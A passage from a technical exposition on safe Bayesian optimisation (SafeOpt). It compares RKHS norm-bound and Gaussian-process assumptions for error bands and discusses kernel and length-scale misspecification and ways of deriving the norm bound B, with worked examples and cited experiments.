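The average is also much lower than the 27 per cent of data sets in which the band failed. The two tests used different data, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap is to be expected because the band's failure doesn't affect safety where f lies above the band or is far from the threshold. SafeOpt also had a correct Lipschitz constant in these runs, which limited how far it could step from a measured setting. The quadrotor version by Berkenkamp and colleagues has no such limit, so its failure rate with β = 2 on these functions could be different.

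### The price of the proved multiplier

With the correct B, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs. On the function where β = 2 had failed 2,862 times, it had no failures in 10,000 runs. The theorem would have allowed up to 100 failures in those 10,000 runs, so the band is wider than these functions require.

Because the band was that wide, 30.4 per cent of the runs never started. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the band after one measurement extends 0.20 on either side of the estimate at that setting if β = 2, but 1.4 if the algorithm computes β with B = 10. If the measurement is less than 1.4 above the threshold, the lower confidence value at that setting falls below the threshold, and the algorithm cannot certify any neighbours. Twenty repetitions at the same setting would narrow the half-width to 0.32, but an entire run in the paper's main comparisons lasts only twenty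 trials.

Every function in the test had a norm of exactly 10, so B = 10 was the smallest value for which the certificate is valid. A real user would have to set B above their best guess of the norm. With B = 20, twice the true norm, the half-width after one measurement was 2.4, and 68 per cent of the runs never started.

With B = 2.5 the certificate is invalid, but the averages do not show this. The average violation rate is 0.859 per cent, below the 1 per cent that δ allows, and final performance is the same as with β = 2. On the worst function, however, 13.38 per cent of runs contained an unsafe trial. The user has one machine and therefore one function, so a low average over a hundred functions does not protect them.

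The Lipschitz-only method had the best score and no violations, but the team gave it a nearly exact L, which a real user would not have. The violation rates in the table also depend on how the team generated the functions. To test β = 2, they combined members of an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, which gives bumpier functions than random sums of kernel bumps do, and they note that such functions seem to be harder for the bands to contain. All the functions had a single input. The experiment therefore shows that β = 2 can fail often when the rest of the model is correct, but it does not give a failure rate for quadrotors.

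### Tuning β as cautious optimisation

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant β = 2 to tune their quadrotor and had no failures in the hardware experiments. Fiedler and colleagues accept that this result and work by Baumann's and Sukhija's teams show that a constant can be useful. However, a few safe runs are weak evidence against a failure rate of a few per cent. If each run had a 3.95 per cent chance of an unsafe trial, ten runs in a row would all be safe about two times in three.

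A constant is easier to defend where an occasional failure is acceptable. Some robots, for example, can fall over without damage, so a fall only wastes a trial. The user can start with β = 2, raise it if the robot falls too often and lower it if the algorithm stops exploring. Fiedler and colleagues call this a form of cautious Bayesian optimisation, and they conclude from their results and the reported successes that SafeOpt in practice delivers cautious behaviour rather than hard safety. They also consider it meaningless to compare the performance of a tuned constant with that of the proved β, because the two solve different problems. The same caveat applies to the performance figures in their own table, where the 88.75 for β = 2 comes from an algorithm that was free to break the constraint.

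They reply to the defence that β cannot be tuned through trials when no failure is tolerable. The user must fix β before the first trial, and the clearest sign that it is too small is an unsafe trial, which the algorithm was supposed to prevent. A constant that worked on another machine does not guarantee safety on a new one. The experiment applied β = 2 to 100 functions of equal norm from the same kernel, and the failure rate on the worst function was seven times the average.

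The same objection applies to Real-β-SafeOpt, because the user also has to choose B before the first trial. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues favoured the proved bounds partly because every ingredient, including the norm bound, has a clear interpretation. By 2024 they were arguing that nobody can currently derive a value for B from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases, and that safety should not depend on B.

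## A random function or a fixed one: two models of the unknown

A user who cannot justify a value for B can still obtain an error band by assuming that f is a random draw from the GP with mean zero and kernel k, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance λ. SafeOpt's certificate instead uses the RKHS assumption that f is one fixed function with ‖f‖ₖ ≤ B. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), who study optimisation with corrupted measurements, list both assumptions as the standard settings of the 2010 paper by Srinivas and colleagues.

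The algorithm computes the same μ and σ in both cases. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) shows that with noise-free measurements, the posterior standard deviation σ(x) is also the largest error the estimate can have at x if f has norm 1. Despite the shared formulas, the two premises contradict each other for the usual kernels, because a draw from the GP lies outside the RKHS with probability one.

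### Why a draw has no finite norm

On a closed and bounded set of settings, one can write any continuous kernel as a sum

k(x, x′) = Σⱼ ηⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′).

The φⱼ are fixed functions, which in common examples are waves of increasing frequency, and the ηⱼ are positive weights that shrink towards zero. Members of the RKHS and draws from the GP are both sums of these waves:

f(x) = Σⱼ √ηⱼ zⱼ φⱼ(x).

They differ in the coefficients zⱼ. A function belongs to the RKHS if Σⱼ zⱼ² is finite, and this sum is its squared norm. In a draw from the GP, the zⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each zⱼ² averages 1, so the squared norm of the first n terms averages n and grows without limit. If B = 10, the squared norm can be at most 100, and a draw typically reaches that limit after about 100 terms. After 200 terms, the probability that the squared norm is still below 100 is less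 than one in a million.

The draw still takes ordinary values because the factor √ηⱼ makes the fast waves very small. The norm divides out that factor, so each wave counts equally toward the norm, however little it adds to f(x).

Kanagawa and colleagues caution that the growing average is not yet a proof. The partial sums converge to the draw in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires, so the limit could have a finite norm even though the partial sums do not stay bounded. A short additional argument closes this gap. Integrating f against φⱼ recovers zⱼ, so if f were in the RKHS, the zⱼ would have a finite sum of squares. But by the law of large numbers, the average of z₁², …, zₙ² tends to 1 with probability one, so the sum is infinite and f is outside the RKHS with probability one.

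Parzen stated this result in 1961 and Kallianpur proved it in 1970. Driscoll showed in 1973 that the RKHS of any other kernel contains the draws with probability either zero or one. Lukić and Beder gave the general condition for this probability to be one in 2001. The other RKHS must contain the RKHS of k, and the squared norms of the functions √ηⱼ φⱼ, measured in that other space, must have a finite sum. In the RKHS of k itself, each of these norms is 1, so the sum is finite only if there are finitely many waves.

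That exception matters for SafeOpt, whose original theorem covers a finite D. On N separate settings a draw has a finite norm, but the squared norm averages N, which follows from a calculation in *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021). On a grid of 1,000 settings the norm is therefore about 32, and a valid β must be at least that large. Under the GP premise, a multiplier of 4.8 covers all 1,000 settings with 99 per cent probability after any one set of measurements. Refining the grid to a million settings raises the norm to about 1,000 but the GP multiplier only to 6.1.

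### Larger spaces that contain the draws

Draws are rougher than members of the RKHS, and for Matérn kernels the difference can be measured in derivatives. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter α and d adjustable inputs is a Sobolev space of order α + d/2. Roughly, its members have that many square-integrable derivatives, though the number need not be whole. A draw belongs only to Sobolev spaces of order below α. For α = 3/2 and two inputs, such as the quadrotor's two gains, members of the RKHS have 2.5 derivatives in this sense and draws have just under 1.5. With ten inputs, the gap is five derivatives.

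The draws can lie in the RKHS of a kernel whose weights shrink more slowly. Steinwart (2014), in *Convergence Types and Rates in Generic Karhunen-Loève Expansions*, studied when this works. In the version that Kanagawa and colleagues present, ηⱼ^θ replaces ηⱼ, with θ between 0 and 1. Relative to the new kernel, the same draw has coefficients zⱼ ηⱼ^((1−θ)/2), and the expected sum of their squares is Σⱼ ηⱼ^(1−θ). If this sum is finite and the new kernel exists, its RKHS contains the draws with probability one. For weights that fall like 1/j⁴, the sum is finite for θ below 3/4. For the squared exponential kernel, any θ below 1 works, so the draws lie only just outside the original RKHS.

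A user who accepts the GP premise could therefore run SafeOpt with the enlarged kernel. The norm of f would then be finite, and the prior would determine the norm's distribution, but SafeOpt would probably certify fewer settings as safe under the rougher model.

For some kernels, no RKHS contains the draws of the GP. Steinwart (2024) proved in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?* that such an RKHS exists for a Matérn GP only if α exceeds d/2, where d is the number of inputs. With α = 3/2, the condition holds only for one or two inputs. The exponential kernel, which is the Matérn kernel with α = 1/2, fails even with one input. *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) extends Driscoll's law to spaces that have a norm but need not have an inner product. The derivation of SafeOpt's band uses an inner product,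 so it does not carry over directly to these spaces.

### What each probability covers

Both premises guarantee that the band contains f with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the noise is random under the RKHS premise, whereas the probability under the GP premise is an average over both functions and noise, so a low failure rate on some functions can offset a high one on others.

Neither guarantee implies the other. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a function drawn from the GP lies outside it with probability one. The RKHS guarantee therefore does not cover such draws, and a band could satisfy the GP guarantee while failing on every function in the RKHS.

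Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, regard the GP premise as the weaker requirement because it admits a wider class of functions. They overstate this class for the squared exponential kernel by equating the sample functions with all continuous functions. Samples can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but Kanagawa and colleagues show that with this kernel the samples themselves are infinitely differentiable with probability one. If the true f has a kink, the GP guarantee does not limit how often the band fails to contain f.

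### An error band without B

Lederer and colleagues assume that f is drawn from a Gaussian process and derive a band from this in three steps. They start with a single setting x, where f(x) has a Gaussian distribution given the data, so it lies more than cσ(x) from μ(x) with probability at most exp(−c²/2).

They then lay a grid of M points over D, so fine that every setting lies within a distance τ of some grid point. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Choosing

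c = √(2 ln(M/δ))

makes this sum at most δ. For a cube with sides of length r in d dimensions, M need be no larger than (1 + r/τ)ᵈ.

The last step covers the settings between grid points. Over a distance τ, f changes by at most Lτ, μ by at most L_μτ, and σ by at most an amount ω(τ). The user can compute L_μ and ω(τ) from the kernel and the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting then satisfies

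|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ cσ(x) + (L + L_μ)τ + cω(τ).

To cover the whole run, the user can divide δ among the trials, giving trial t a share proportional to 1/t². Adaptive choices do not require a self-normalised inequality here because, under the GP premise, the distribution of f(x) given the data is the same whether the user fixed the settings beforehand or chose them from earlier results.

The union bound widens the band only slightly because c depends on the logarithm of M. Take the earlier example of 20 well-separated trials with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and let D be an interval of length 1 with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.01. With τ = 10⁻⁸ the grid has about 100 million points, but c is only 7.7 at the twentieth trial. The half-width at a measured setting is 0.80, of which 0.04 comes from the gaps in the grid, compared with 2.0 for the standard RKHS band with B = 10.

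Instead of B, the user needs a correct prior distribution with kernel parameters known in advance, Gaussian noise of known variance, and a Lipschitz constant L. Lederer and colleagues expect that L can often be obtained from simple physical models for control systems. Otherwise, L can be derived from the prior, because the derivative of a draw from a GP is itself a draw from another GP, whose kernel comes from differentiating k. They bound the largest value this derivative is likely to reach, which gives an L that holds with probability at least 1 − δ_L. Their proof requires a kernel with continuous partial derivatives up to fourth order, which excludes Matérn kernels with α = 3/2 or less.

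They tested this on a simulated system with f(x) = 1 − sin(x₁) + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), using 81 measurements. The derived L was between 10 and 100 times too large. This hardly matters in their band, where L is multiplied by the tiny τ, but it would make every step in SafeOpt's stepping rule 10 to 100 times shorter. The test also provides little evidence about the GP premise itself, because they wrote the formula for f themselves and fitted the kernel's parameters to the data.

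### One plant or a population of plants

The case for the RKHS premise starts from the fact that an engineer has one particular system to control. Robust control, which designs controllers for imperfectly known systems, assumes that the true system is fixed and seeks a set that contains it. *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) relaxes this approach only as far as noisy data require. The GP posterior does not directly provide such a set, because its probabilities also average over systems other than the one the engineer has.

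Lederer and colleagues answer that the RKHS bounds are unusable in practice. They object to the restrictions on the noise, to the maximum information gain, and to the norm of an unknown system, which is hard to verify. The determinant formula for sub-Gaussian noise resolves the first two objections but not the third. Engineers can, by contrast, base a prior on things they know. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021), the same team fits the kernel's parameters to the data while forcing the prior to agree with known limits on the derivatives of f.

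A prior can agree with a few known limits and still be wrong elsewhere. B is a single number, while a GP assigns a probability to every possible pattern of values, including the rare ones that cause accidents. The prior is easiest to defend where there are many similar machines, because their measured behaviour can be used to test it.

A prior that is right for such a population can still be wrong for one member of it. Suppose a factory's machines follow the GP, measurements have no noise, and the safety threshold is 0. The kernel value between the seed x₁ and a neighbouring setting x₂ is 0.9, and a first trial gives f(x₁) = 1.5. Among machines with this value at x₁, f(x₂) has a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.44, and about one in a thousand is unsafe at x₂. The lower end of a three-standard-deviation band is 0.04, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm certifies x₂ on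 all of these machines, including the unsafe ones.

On a machine with f(x₂) = −0.5, the algorithm makes this mistake in every run. The GP guarantee still holds because such machines are rare enough. A manufacturer might accept that failure rate across all the machines it makes. Before the first run, an owner who knows only where the machine came from can reasonably estimate the risk as one in a thousand.

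Without noise, the RKHS band is μ(x) ± Bσ(x). With B = 10, it extends down to −3.0 at x₂, so the algorithm does not certify x₂. This protects the owner of the bad machine but withholds a safe setting from the owners of the other 999. With B = 3, the band is the same as the Bayesian one, and the algorithm fails on the same machine. Any function with values 1.5 and −0.5 at these two settings has a norm of at least 4.5, so the bound B = 3 was false for that machine.

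But B = 10 is also false, for every machine the factory makes. Their norms are infinite on a continuous range of settings, and nearly all lie between 29 and 34 on a grid of 1,000 settings. The RKHS certificate therefore covers none of these machines, even though its band was wide enough at x₂. In the example with 20 noisy trials, the certificate again does not apply, but if f is a draw from the GP and the noise is Gaussian, the band computed with B = 10 still contains f with probability above 99 per cent, because it is wider at every setting than the band of Lederer and colleagues.

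## Choosing the kernel, and what happens when it is wrong

A norm bound has meaning only for a given kernel, because the same function can have norm 1 under one kernel, norm 2 under another and no finite norm under a third. Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters*, note that users typically pick the kernel family by rule of thumb and then fit its hyperparameters, such as the length scale ℓ, to a small amount of data. The certificate assumes that both the family and the hyperparameters are correct from the first trial.

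### What the choice commits the user to

The kernel family determines how smooth f has to be. A Matérn kernel requires a limited number of derivatives, while the squared exponential kernel requires f to be analytic, so that its values on any short interval determine it everywhere else. Ordinary engineering quantities may not be analytic. For example, if every crash receives the same minimum score, the score is flat over one range of gains and varies over another, which is impossible for an analytic function. Even a non-zero constant lies outside the squared exponential RKHS on an interval. Lederer and colleagues stated in 2021 that, in general, the smoother the kernel, the smaller the space of functions that the RKHS bounds cover.

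Within a family, the length scale determines how heavily the norm penalises fast variation. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two settings, one can write the norm in terms of frequencies. With one input,

‖f‖ₖ² = (1/2π) ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω.

The Fourier transform f̂(ω) measures how much of the wave with frequency ω the function f contains, and k̂(ω) does the same for the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues describe this form of the norm, in their 2024 paper, as a generalised energy that penalises high frequencies. For the squared exponential kernel,

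k̂(ω) = ℓ√(2π) · exp(−ℓ²ω²/2).

A longer ℓ makes k̂ shrink faster as the frequency rises. Since the norm divides by k̂, the same high-frequency component of f then adds more to the norm.

### One bump under different length scales

Suppose f is a Gaussian bump of width 1, f(x) = exp(−x²/2). Its transform is √(2π) · exp(−ω²/2), so

‖f‖ₖ² = (1/(ℓ√(2π))) ∫ exp(−(1 − ℓ²/2)ω²) dω = 1/(ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)).

| Length scale ℓ in the GP | Squared norm of the bump | Norm |
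|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.09 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 3.57 | 1.89 |
| √2 ≈ 1.414 or more | infinite | infinite |

At ℓ = 1 the function is a single kernel bump, and its norm is at its lowest. The norm rises steeply as ℓ approaches √2. A user who enters ℓ = 1.40 and B = 2 has a valid norm bound, but at ℓ = 1.41 the norm is 2.55 and the bound is false. For ℓ ≥ √2, the integrand no longer falls as the frequency rises, so the integral is infinite and the bump is outside the RKHS.

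Restricting the problem to a short interval does not make the bump's norm finite. Both the bump and the members of the RKHS are analytic, so any member that matched the bump on the interval would have to match it everywhere. As with draws from a GP, a finite grid makes the norm finite, but not necessarily small. With ℓ = 2 and the three settings −1, 0 and 1, the squared norm of the bump is 4.1. With five evenly spaced settings over the same range it is 28, and it grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

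### Why too short is safer than too long

Now let f be any function in the squared exponential RKHS with length scale ℓ₀, and suppose the user enters ℓ instead. The contribution of frequency ω to the squared norm changes by the factor

(ℓ₀/ℓ) · exp((ℓ² − ℓ₀²)ω²/2).

If ℓ is shorter than ℓ₀, the exponential is at most 1, so the squared norm grows by a factor of at most ℓ₀/ℓ. With d inputs, this limit becomes (ℓ₀/ℓ)ᵈ, so the norm itself grows by a factor of at most (ℓ₀/ℓ)^(d/2). The RKHS with the shorter length scale therefore contains every function in the RKHS with the longer one, and a user who has underestimated ℓ can restore the certificate by raising B. If ℓ is half of ℓ₀, raising B by a factor of 1.41 is enough with one input, but ten inputs may need a factor of 32.

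Fiedler and colleagues gave a stronger result in their 2021 paper on uncertainty bounds. In Proposition 4, they state that the error band holds "without change" when the GP uses a shorter length scale than the true one. They derive this from a proposition that requires the norm not to increase when a function moves into the larger RKHS. But the bump's norm rises from 1 to 1.23 when ℓ falls from 1 to 0.5. The larger RKHS does contain the smaller one, but B has to include the inflation factor.

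A short length scale also slows exploration. In the made-up example with one gain, the error band alone certified the gains within 0.11 of the seed when ℓ was 0.5 and β was 6. Halving ℓ to 0.25 with the same β halves this distance, because the kernel depends only on distance divided by ℓ. With ten gains, halving the distance in every direction divides the certified volume by about a thousand.

If ℓ is greater than ℓ₀, the exponential factor grows without limit, so no increase in B covers every function in the original RKHS. Even a small overestimate of ℓ can make a function's norm infinite. For example, a bump of width 0.72 has a squared norm of 2.7 at ℓ = 1 but an infinite norm at ℓ = 1.02.

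A wrong length scale does less harm with Matérn kernels, because their k̂ falls only as a power of the frequency. For a given smoothness parameter α, changing the length scale leaves the set of functions the same and changes only their norms, so the kernel premise still holds, though the norm bound may not. If ℓ is too long, the norm grows by a factor of at most (ℓ/ℓ₀)^α. With α = 3/2 and a length scale four times too long, that factor is at most 8, so a user who had entered B = 10 would need at most B = 80.

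### Can a universal kernel avoid the problem?

Many common kernels, including the squared exponential, are universal, which means that on a closed and bounded set of settings, their RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. This does not make the kernel premise harmless. As Fiedler and colleagues point out, the theorem assumes that f itself is in the RKHS, which is a much stricter condition than having a close approximation there.

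One can still try to build a certificate on a nearby function g in the RKHS. Suppose |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e at every setting. Each measurement then equals g(xᵢ) plus noise plus an error of at most e. Following these errors through the weights wᵢ(x) in the formula for the posterior mean gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + e · (1 + Σᵢ |wᵢ(x)|),

where β now uses a bound on the norm of g. At a measured setting far from all others, the extra term is about 2e. This band protects safety, so the universal-kernel argument does work for a user who knows both e and the norm of g.

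The norm of g grows without limit as its largest error shrinks to zero. For the bump of width 1 and a GP with ℓ = 2, we can construct g by removing all waves in the bump above a cut-off frequency. The norm of g is then about 8 for a largest error of 0.01, about 57 for 0.001 and about 450 for 0.0001. A better approximation method might lower these numbers but would not stop the growth. If the norms stayed bounded as the error went to zero, the limit f would have a norm within the same bound and so would be in the RKHS, which it is not. The user therefore has to accept either an error allowance that further measurements do not remove or a norm bound so large that it may prevent exploration.

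### Experiments with the wrong length scale

Fiedler and colleagues tested both directions of error in 2021. They generated 50 functions on the interval from −1 to 1 from a squared exponential RKHS, drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements for each, and checked whether the band contained the whole function. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the GP used 0.2, the band contained the whole function for every data set, even though they had not inflated B.

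They then swapped the two values. For δ = 0.01, the band's failure rate exceeded δ on 6 of the 50 functions, and for δ = 0.0001 on 13. The wrong kernel also lowered the average β, from 4.45 to 4.16 for δ = 0.01, because the model treated neighbouring measurements as more redundant than they were, so a user monitoring β would not have noticed the problem.

All 50 functions in this test were outside the GP's RKHS, since 0.5 is more than √2 times 0.2. The theorem covered none of them, yet the failure rate stayed within the permitted limit for most. When the team generated functions as random sums of kernel bumps instead of from an orthonormal basis, they found no excess failures, although those functions were also outside the RKHS. Simulations can therefore fail to reveal the danger of a wrong kernel if the test functions are too easy.

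Fiedler and colleagues showed the effect in a 2024 paper by running Real-β-SafeOpt with Matérn kernels and a GP length scale four times the true one. They reported safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but also reported that the worst function had violations in 943 of its 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an average over functions cannot exceed the rate on the worst one. Both figures appear in the March 2024 preprint and in the version published that September. Either one is around ten times the 1 per cent that δ was meant to allow.

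With Matérn kernels, the functions in this experiment remained in the GP's RKHS, but the norm bound probably failed. The team set the bound to 10, the functions' norm under the correct length scale. If the kernel had α = 3/2, as in the paper's other Matérn runs, the norm under the wrong length scale could be as high as 80.

They also gave the GP a length scale one fifth of the true one, and report no violations but a larger loss of performance than in the opposite case. In a third test, they generated functions from a Matérn kernel with α = 3/2 and gave the GP a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale. Performance hardly changed, and they suspect that the right length scale matters more than the right kernel family. But the test functions were sums of Matérn kernel functions, which are not analytic, so all of them lay outside the squared exponential RKHS. The paper doesn't report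 how many violations occurred in this test, and similar performance does not show that the runs were equally safe.

### Fitting the length scale to the data

The usual way to set ℓ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP model gives to the measurements. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

−½ ln det(K + λI) − ½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The first term favors simple models with long length scales, and the second favors models that fit the data well. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) warn in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that with few measurements, both short and long length scales can explain the data. The likelihood is then nearly flat, and the length scale that maximizes it may be far too long.

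As an extreme case, suppose the threshold is 0, λ = 0.01, and the only two trials, at neighbouring gains, return 1.5 and 1.4. The likelihood keeps increasing with ℓ, so the best fit is an infinite length scale, which means that f is constant. Under that model, the estimate is 1.44 and σ is 0.07 at every gain. Even with β = 6, the lower end of the band is about 1.0 everywhere, so the algorithm would certify every gain in the search range, including those that crash the vehicle.

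This kind of failure is especially likely at the start of safe exploration, when all measurements come from a small region around the seed. More data usually improve the fit, but no finite set of measurements can rule out finer variation between the measured points. The band's proof also assumes that the user fixed the kernel without looking at the data. Fiedler and colleagues call the proper treatment of fitted hyperparameters an important open question.

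### Error bands that allow for a wrong kernel

Some remedies widen the band so that it still contains f, as a safety certificate requires. Theorem 5 of Fiedler and colleagues applies when f has norm at most B under a true kernel k̃, the GP uses a different kernel k, and the two kernels never differ by more than a known number Δ. To widen the band after t trials, the theorem replaces λ with λ + tΔ in the formula for β, increases σ, and adds a term proportional to the overall size of the measurements.

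In the test with the length scale too long, this wider band contained all 50 functions in all repetitions, but its average width was between 95 and 97, which the paper describes as "some conservatism". A norm of 2 already confines each function to values between −2 and 2, so a band of width 4 would have contained them all without using any data.

Part of the excess comes from the theorem as printed, in which the term that depends on the measurements does not disappear when Δ = 0. With a single measurement of 1.5 and λ = 0.01, this term adds about 150 to the half-width at the measured setting, even if the two kernels are identical. The theorem establishes that a finite allowance exists, but in this form it could not guide an experiment. The user would also need to know Δ, which requires knowing roughly what the true kernel is.

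Capone and colleagues try to obtain the range of length scales from the data. They adopt the Bayesian premise that f is a draw from a GP and add a second prior, called a hyperprior, for the length scale. The method has three steps:

1. Use the measurements and the hyperprior to find an interval from ℓ_short to ℓ_long that contains the true length scale with a chosen probability.
2. Compute σ with ℓ_short. For any length scale in the interval, the true σ is at most γ times this value, where γ² is the ratio ℓ_long/ℓ_short, or the product of these ratios if there are several inputs.
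3. Multiply this σ by γ(b + 2‖y‖/√λ), where b is the largest confidence multiplier needed for any length scale in the interval and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared measurements.

The resulting band covers every length scale in the interval at once. It includes the term 2‖y‖/√λ because the estimate μ also changes with the length scale.

That term is too large for SafeOpt to certify any setting when the prior mean is zero and the threshold is 0. Since μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements with weights satisfying λ‖w(x)‖² ≤ σ²(x), |μ(x)| is at most ‖y‖σ(x)/√λ. The term therefore adds at least 2|μ(x)| to the half-width, so the lower end of the band is below zero at every setting, whatever the data. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller number in its place if the user compares the estimates for different length scales and finds that they nearly agree. The band may then be narrow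 enough to certify something, but the safety of each trial depends on that comparison being thorough.

Their probability is also an average over functions, and now over length scales. They considered a version for a fixed f with bounded norm, but saw no obvious way to narrow the set of candidate length scales there.

### Methods that protect only the search

Other remedies guarantee low regret, which is the total shortfall in performance compared with always using the best setting. Such a guarantee can hold even if some trials are very bad, as long as they become rare.

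In *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) gradually shorten the length scale during the run. Because the RKHSs are nested, this expands the model's function space until it contains f, after which the algorithm can find the optimum. The effect of a poor start on average performance fades as trials accumulate. In safe exploration, however, the first trials may be unsafe because the length scale may still be too long. Capone and colleagues therefore judge the method unsuitable for safety-critical settings. Margraf and colleagues add that its schedule does not depend on the data and is known to cause too much exploration.

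*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) analyses regret when f lies within a bounded distance of a function in the RKHS. The error allowance derived above for a nearby function g addresses the same situation, but their result concerns performance rather than safety. Fiedler and colleagues caution that the algorithms in both papers may try unsafe settings.

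More recent work replaces the single kernel with a list of candidates. Margraf and colleagues trace this approach to papers by Ziomek and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, which Sandberg and Chehreghani extended in 2026. The algorithm from Margraf and colleagues minimises conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. They show why the length scale matters for this goal with an example in which losses form a narrow ridge. A model with length scale 0.04 captures the ridge, while one with length scale 3.0 smooths it away, and the resulting recommendation is close to the worst available design.

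The user supplies a finite list of GP models. At least one must be correct, meaning that f is in its RKHS with norm at most B. The algorithm adds up each candidate's prediction errors over the trials in which it relied on that candidate. If the total is larger than noise and the candidate's own error bands can explain, the algorithm deletes the candidate. With high probability, a correct candidate is never deleted. Regret then grows at the same rate as for an algorithm that knows the right model, apart from a factor equal to the number of candidates.

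This theorem limits the loss of performance but doesn't guarantee that each trial stays above a safety threshold. The algorithm even chooses its trials optimistically, relying on whichever remaining candidate predicts the lowest risk.

The same list could protect safety under a different rule, in which the algorithm certifies a setting only if the error band of every surviving candidate shows it to be safe. If a correct candidate is among them and its band holds, every certified setting is safe, however wrong the other candidates are. Exploration is slower under this rule because hardly any candidates have failed the test in the early trials, so the algorithm can try only the settings that the most cautious model on the list allows.

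## The norm bound: what the number means and why data cannot supply it

After choosing a kernel, the user must set B to a number at least as large as the norm of the unknown function. This requires knowing what the norm measures and where a bound on it could come from.

### Three ways to read the norm

The squared norm of a finite sum of kernel bumps is αᵀKα, the double sum over weights and kernel values given earlier. If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3, and the sum of four such bumps far apart has norm 6, so the norm grows with the number of separate features as well as their height. The GP's estimate μ is such a sum, so the user can compute its norm exactly. But as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, a function in the RKHS need not be a finite sum, so this formula does not give the norm of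 the unknown f.

The norm can also be read in terms of the GP prior. For any settings and any weights c,

|Σᵢ cᵢ f(xᵢ)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ · √(cᵀKc),

and the square root is the standard deviation that the prior gives to the same combination of values. A user who enters B = 10 asserts that no value of f, no difference between two values and no other weighted combination lies more than ten prior standard deviations from zero. The norm is the smallest number for which this is true.

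The third reading uses derivatives. The Fourier formula for the norm divides the energy of f at frequency ω by k̂(ω). Differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its size by ω, so a penalty on high frequencies is also a penalty on derivatives. For Matérn kernels, 1/k̂ grows like a power of ω, and the norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm, which adds up squared derivatives to a fixed order. "Equivalent" means that each norm is at most a constant times the other. This settles whether the norm of f is finite, but the user needs the constants to get a number. For the squared exponential kernel, 1/k̂ grows exponentially, and derivatives of every order enter. With one input that ranges over the whole real line,

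‖f‖ₖ² = (1/(ℓ√(2π))) Σₙ (ℓ²ⁿ/(2ⁿ n!)) ∫ (f⁽ⁿ⁾(x))² dx,

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative and the sum starts at n = 0.

### Deriving B from height and slope

For the exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), the norm on the interval from 0 to 1 has a short exact formula:

‖f‖ₖ² = ½ [f(0)² + f(1)² + ∫ (ℓ f′(x)² + f(x)²/ℓ) dx].

The integral comes from the Fourier formula, because 1/k̂(ω) = (1 + ℓ²ω²)/(2ℓ). The other two terms account for the ends of the interval. The norm of f on [0, 1] is the smallest norm among all extensions of f to the whole line. The extension that attains this minimum decays exponentially on both sides, which adds f(0)²/2 on the left and f(1)²/2 on the right.

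The wave sin(2πx) completes one cycle and is zero at both ends, with ∫f² = 0.5 and ∫f′² = 19.7. For ℓ = 0.2, its squared norm is ½(0.2 · 19.7 + 0.5/0.2) = 3.2, so its norm is 1.8. The wave sin(10πx) has the same height but completes five cycles, and its norm is 7.1.

Now suppose the user knows only that |f(x)| is at most M and that f has Lipschitz constant L. Replacing each term by its largest possible value gives

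‖f‖ₖ² ≤ M² + ½(ℓL² + M²/ℓ).

With the exact M and L of the two waves, this gives B = 2.7 and B = 10.1, about 1.5 times the true norms. The kernel assumption also holds, because every Lipschitz function on [0, 1] belongs to this RKHS for any length scale.

This is a counterexample to Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 view that nobody could yet derive B from realistic knowledge in non-trivial cases. Many performance scores have a known range, and SafeOpt already requires the user to supply L.

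However, this B is of little use. Suppose M = 1, L = 10, ℓ = 0.2 and h = 0, and a noise-free trial returns 0.8. The formula gives B = 3.7, and the error band μ ± Bσ certifies only the settings within 0.005 of the trial. With the same L, the Lipschitz rule certifies all settings within 0.08. The exponential kernel allows very jagged functions, so its band widens steeply next to each measurement, and converting L into a norm discards most of the information in L.

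Smoother kernels give better bands but need more prior knowledge. For the Matérn kernel with α = 3/2 on the same interval,

‖f‖ₖ² = f(0)² + (ℓ²/3) f′(0)² + (ℓ³/(12√3)) ∫ (f″ + (2√3/ℓ) f′ + (3/ℓ²) f)² dx.

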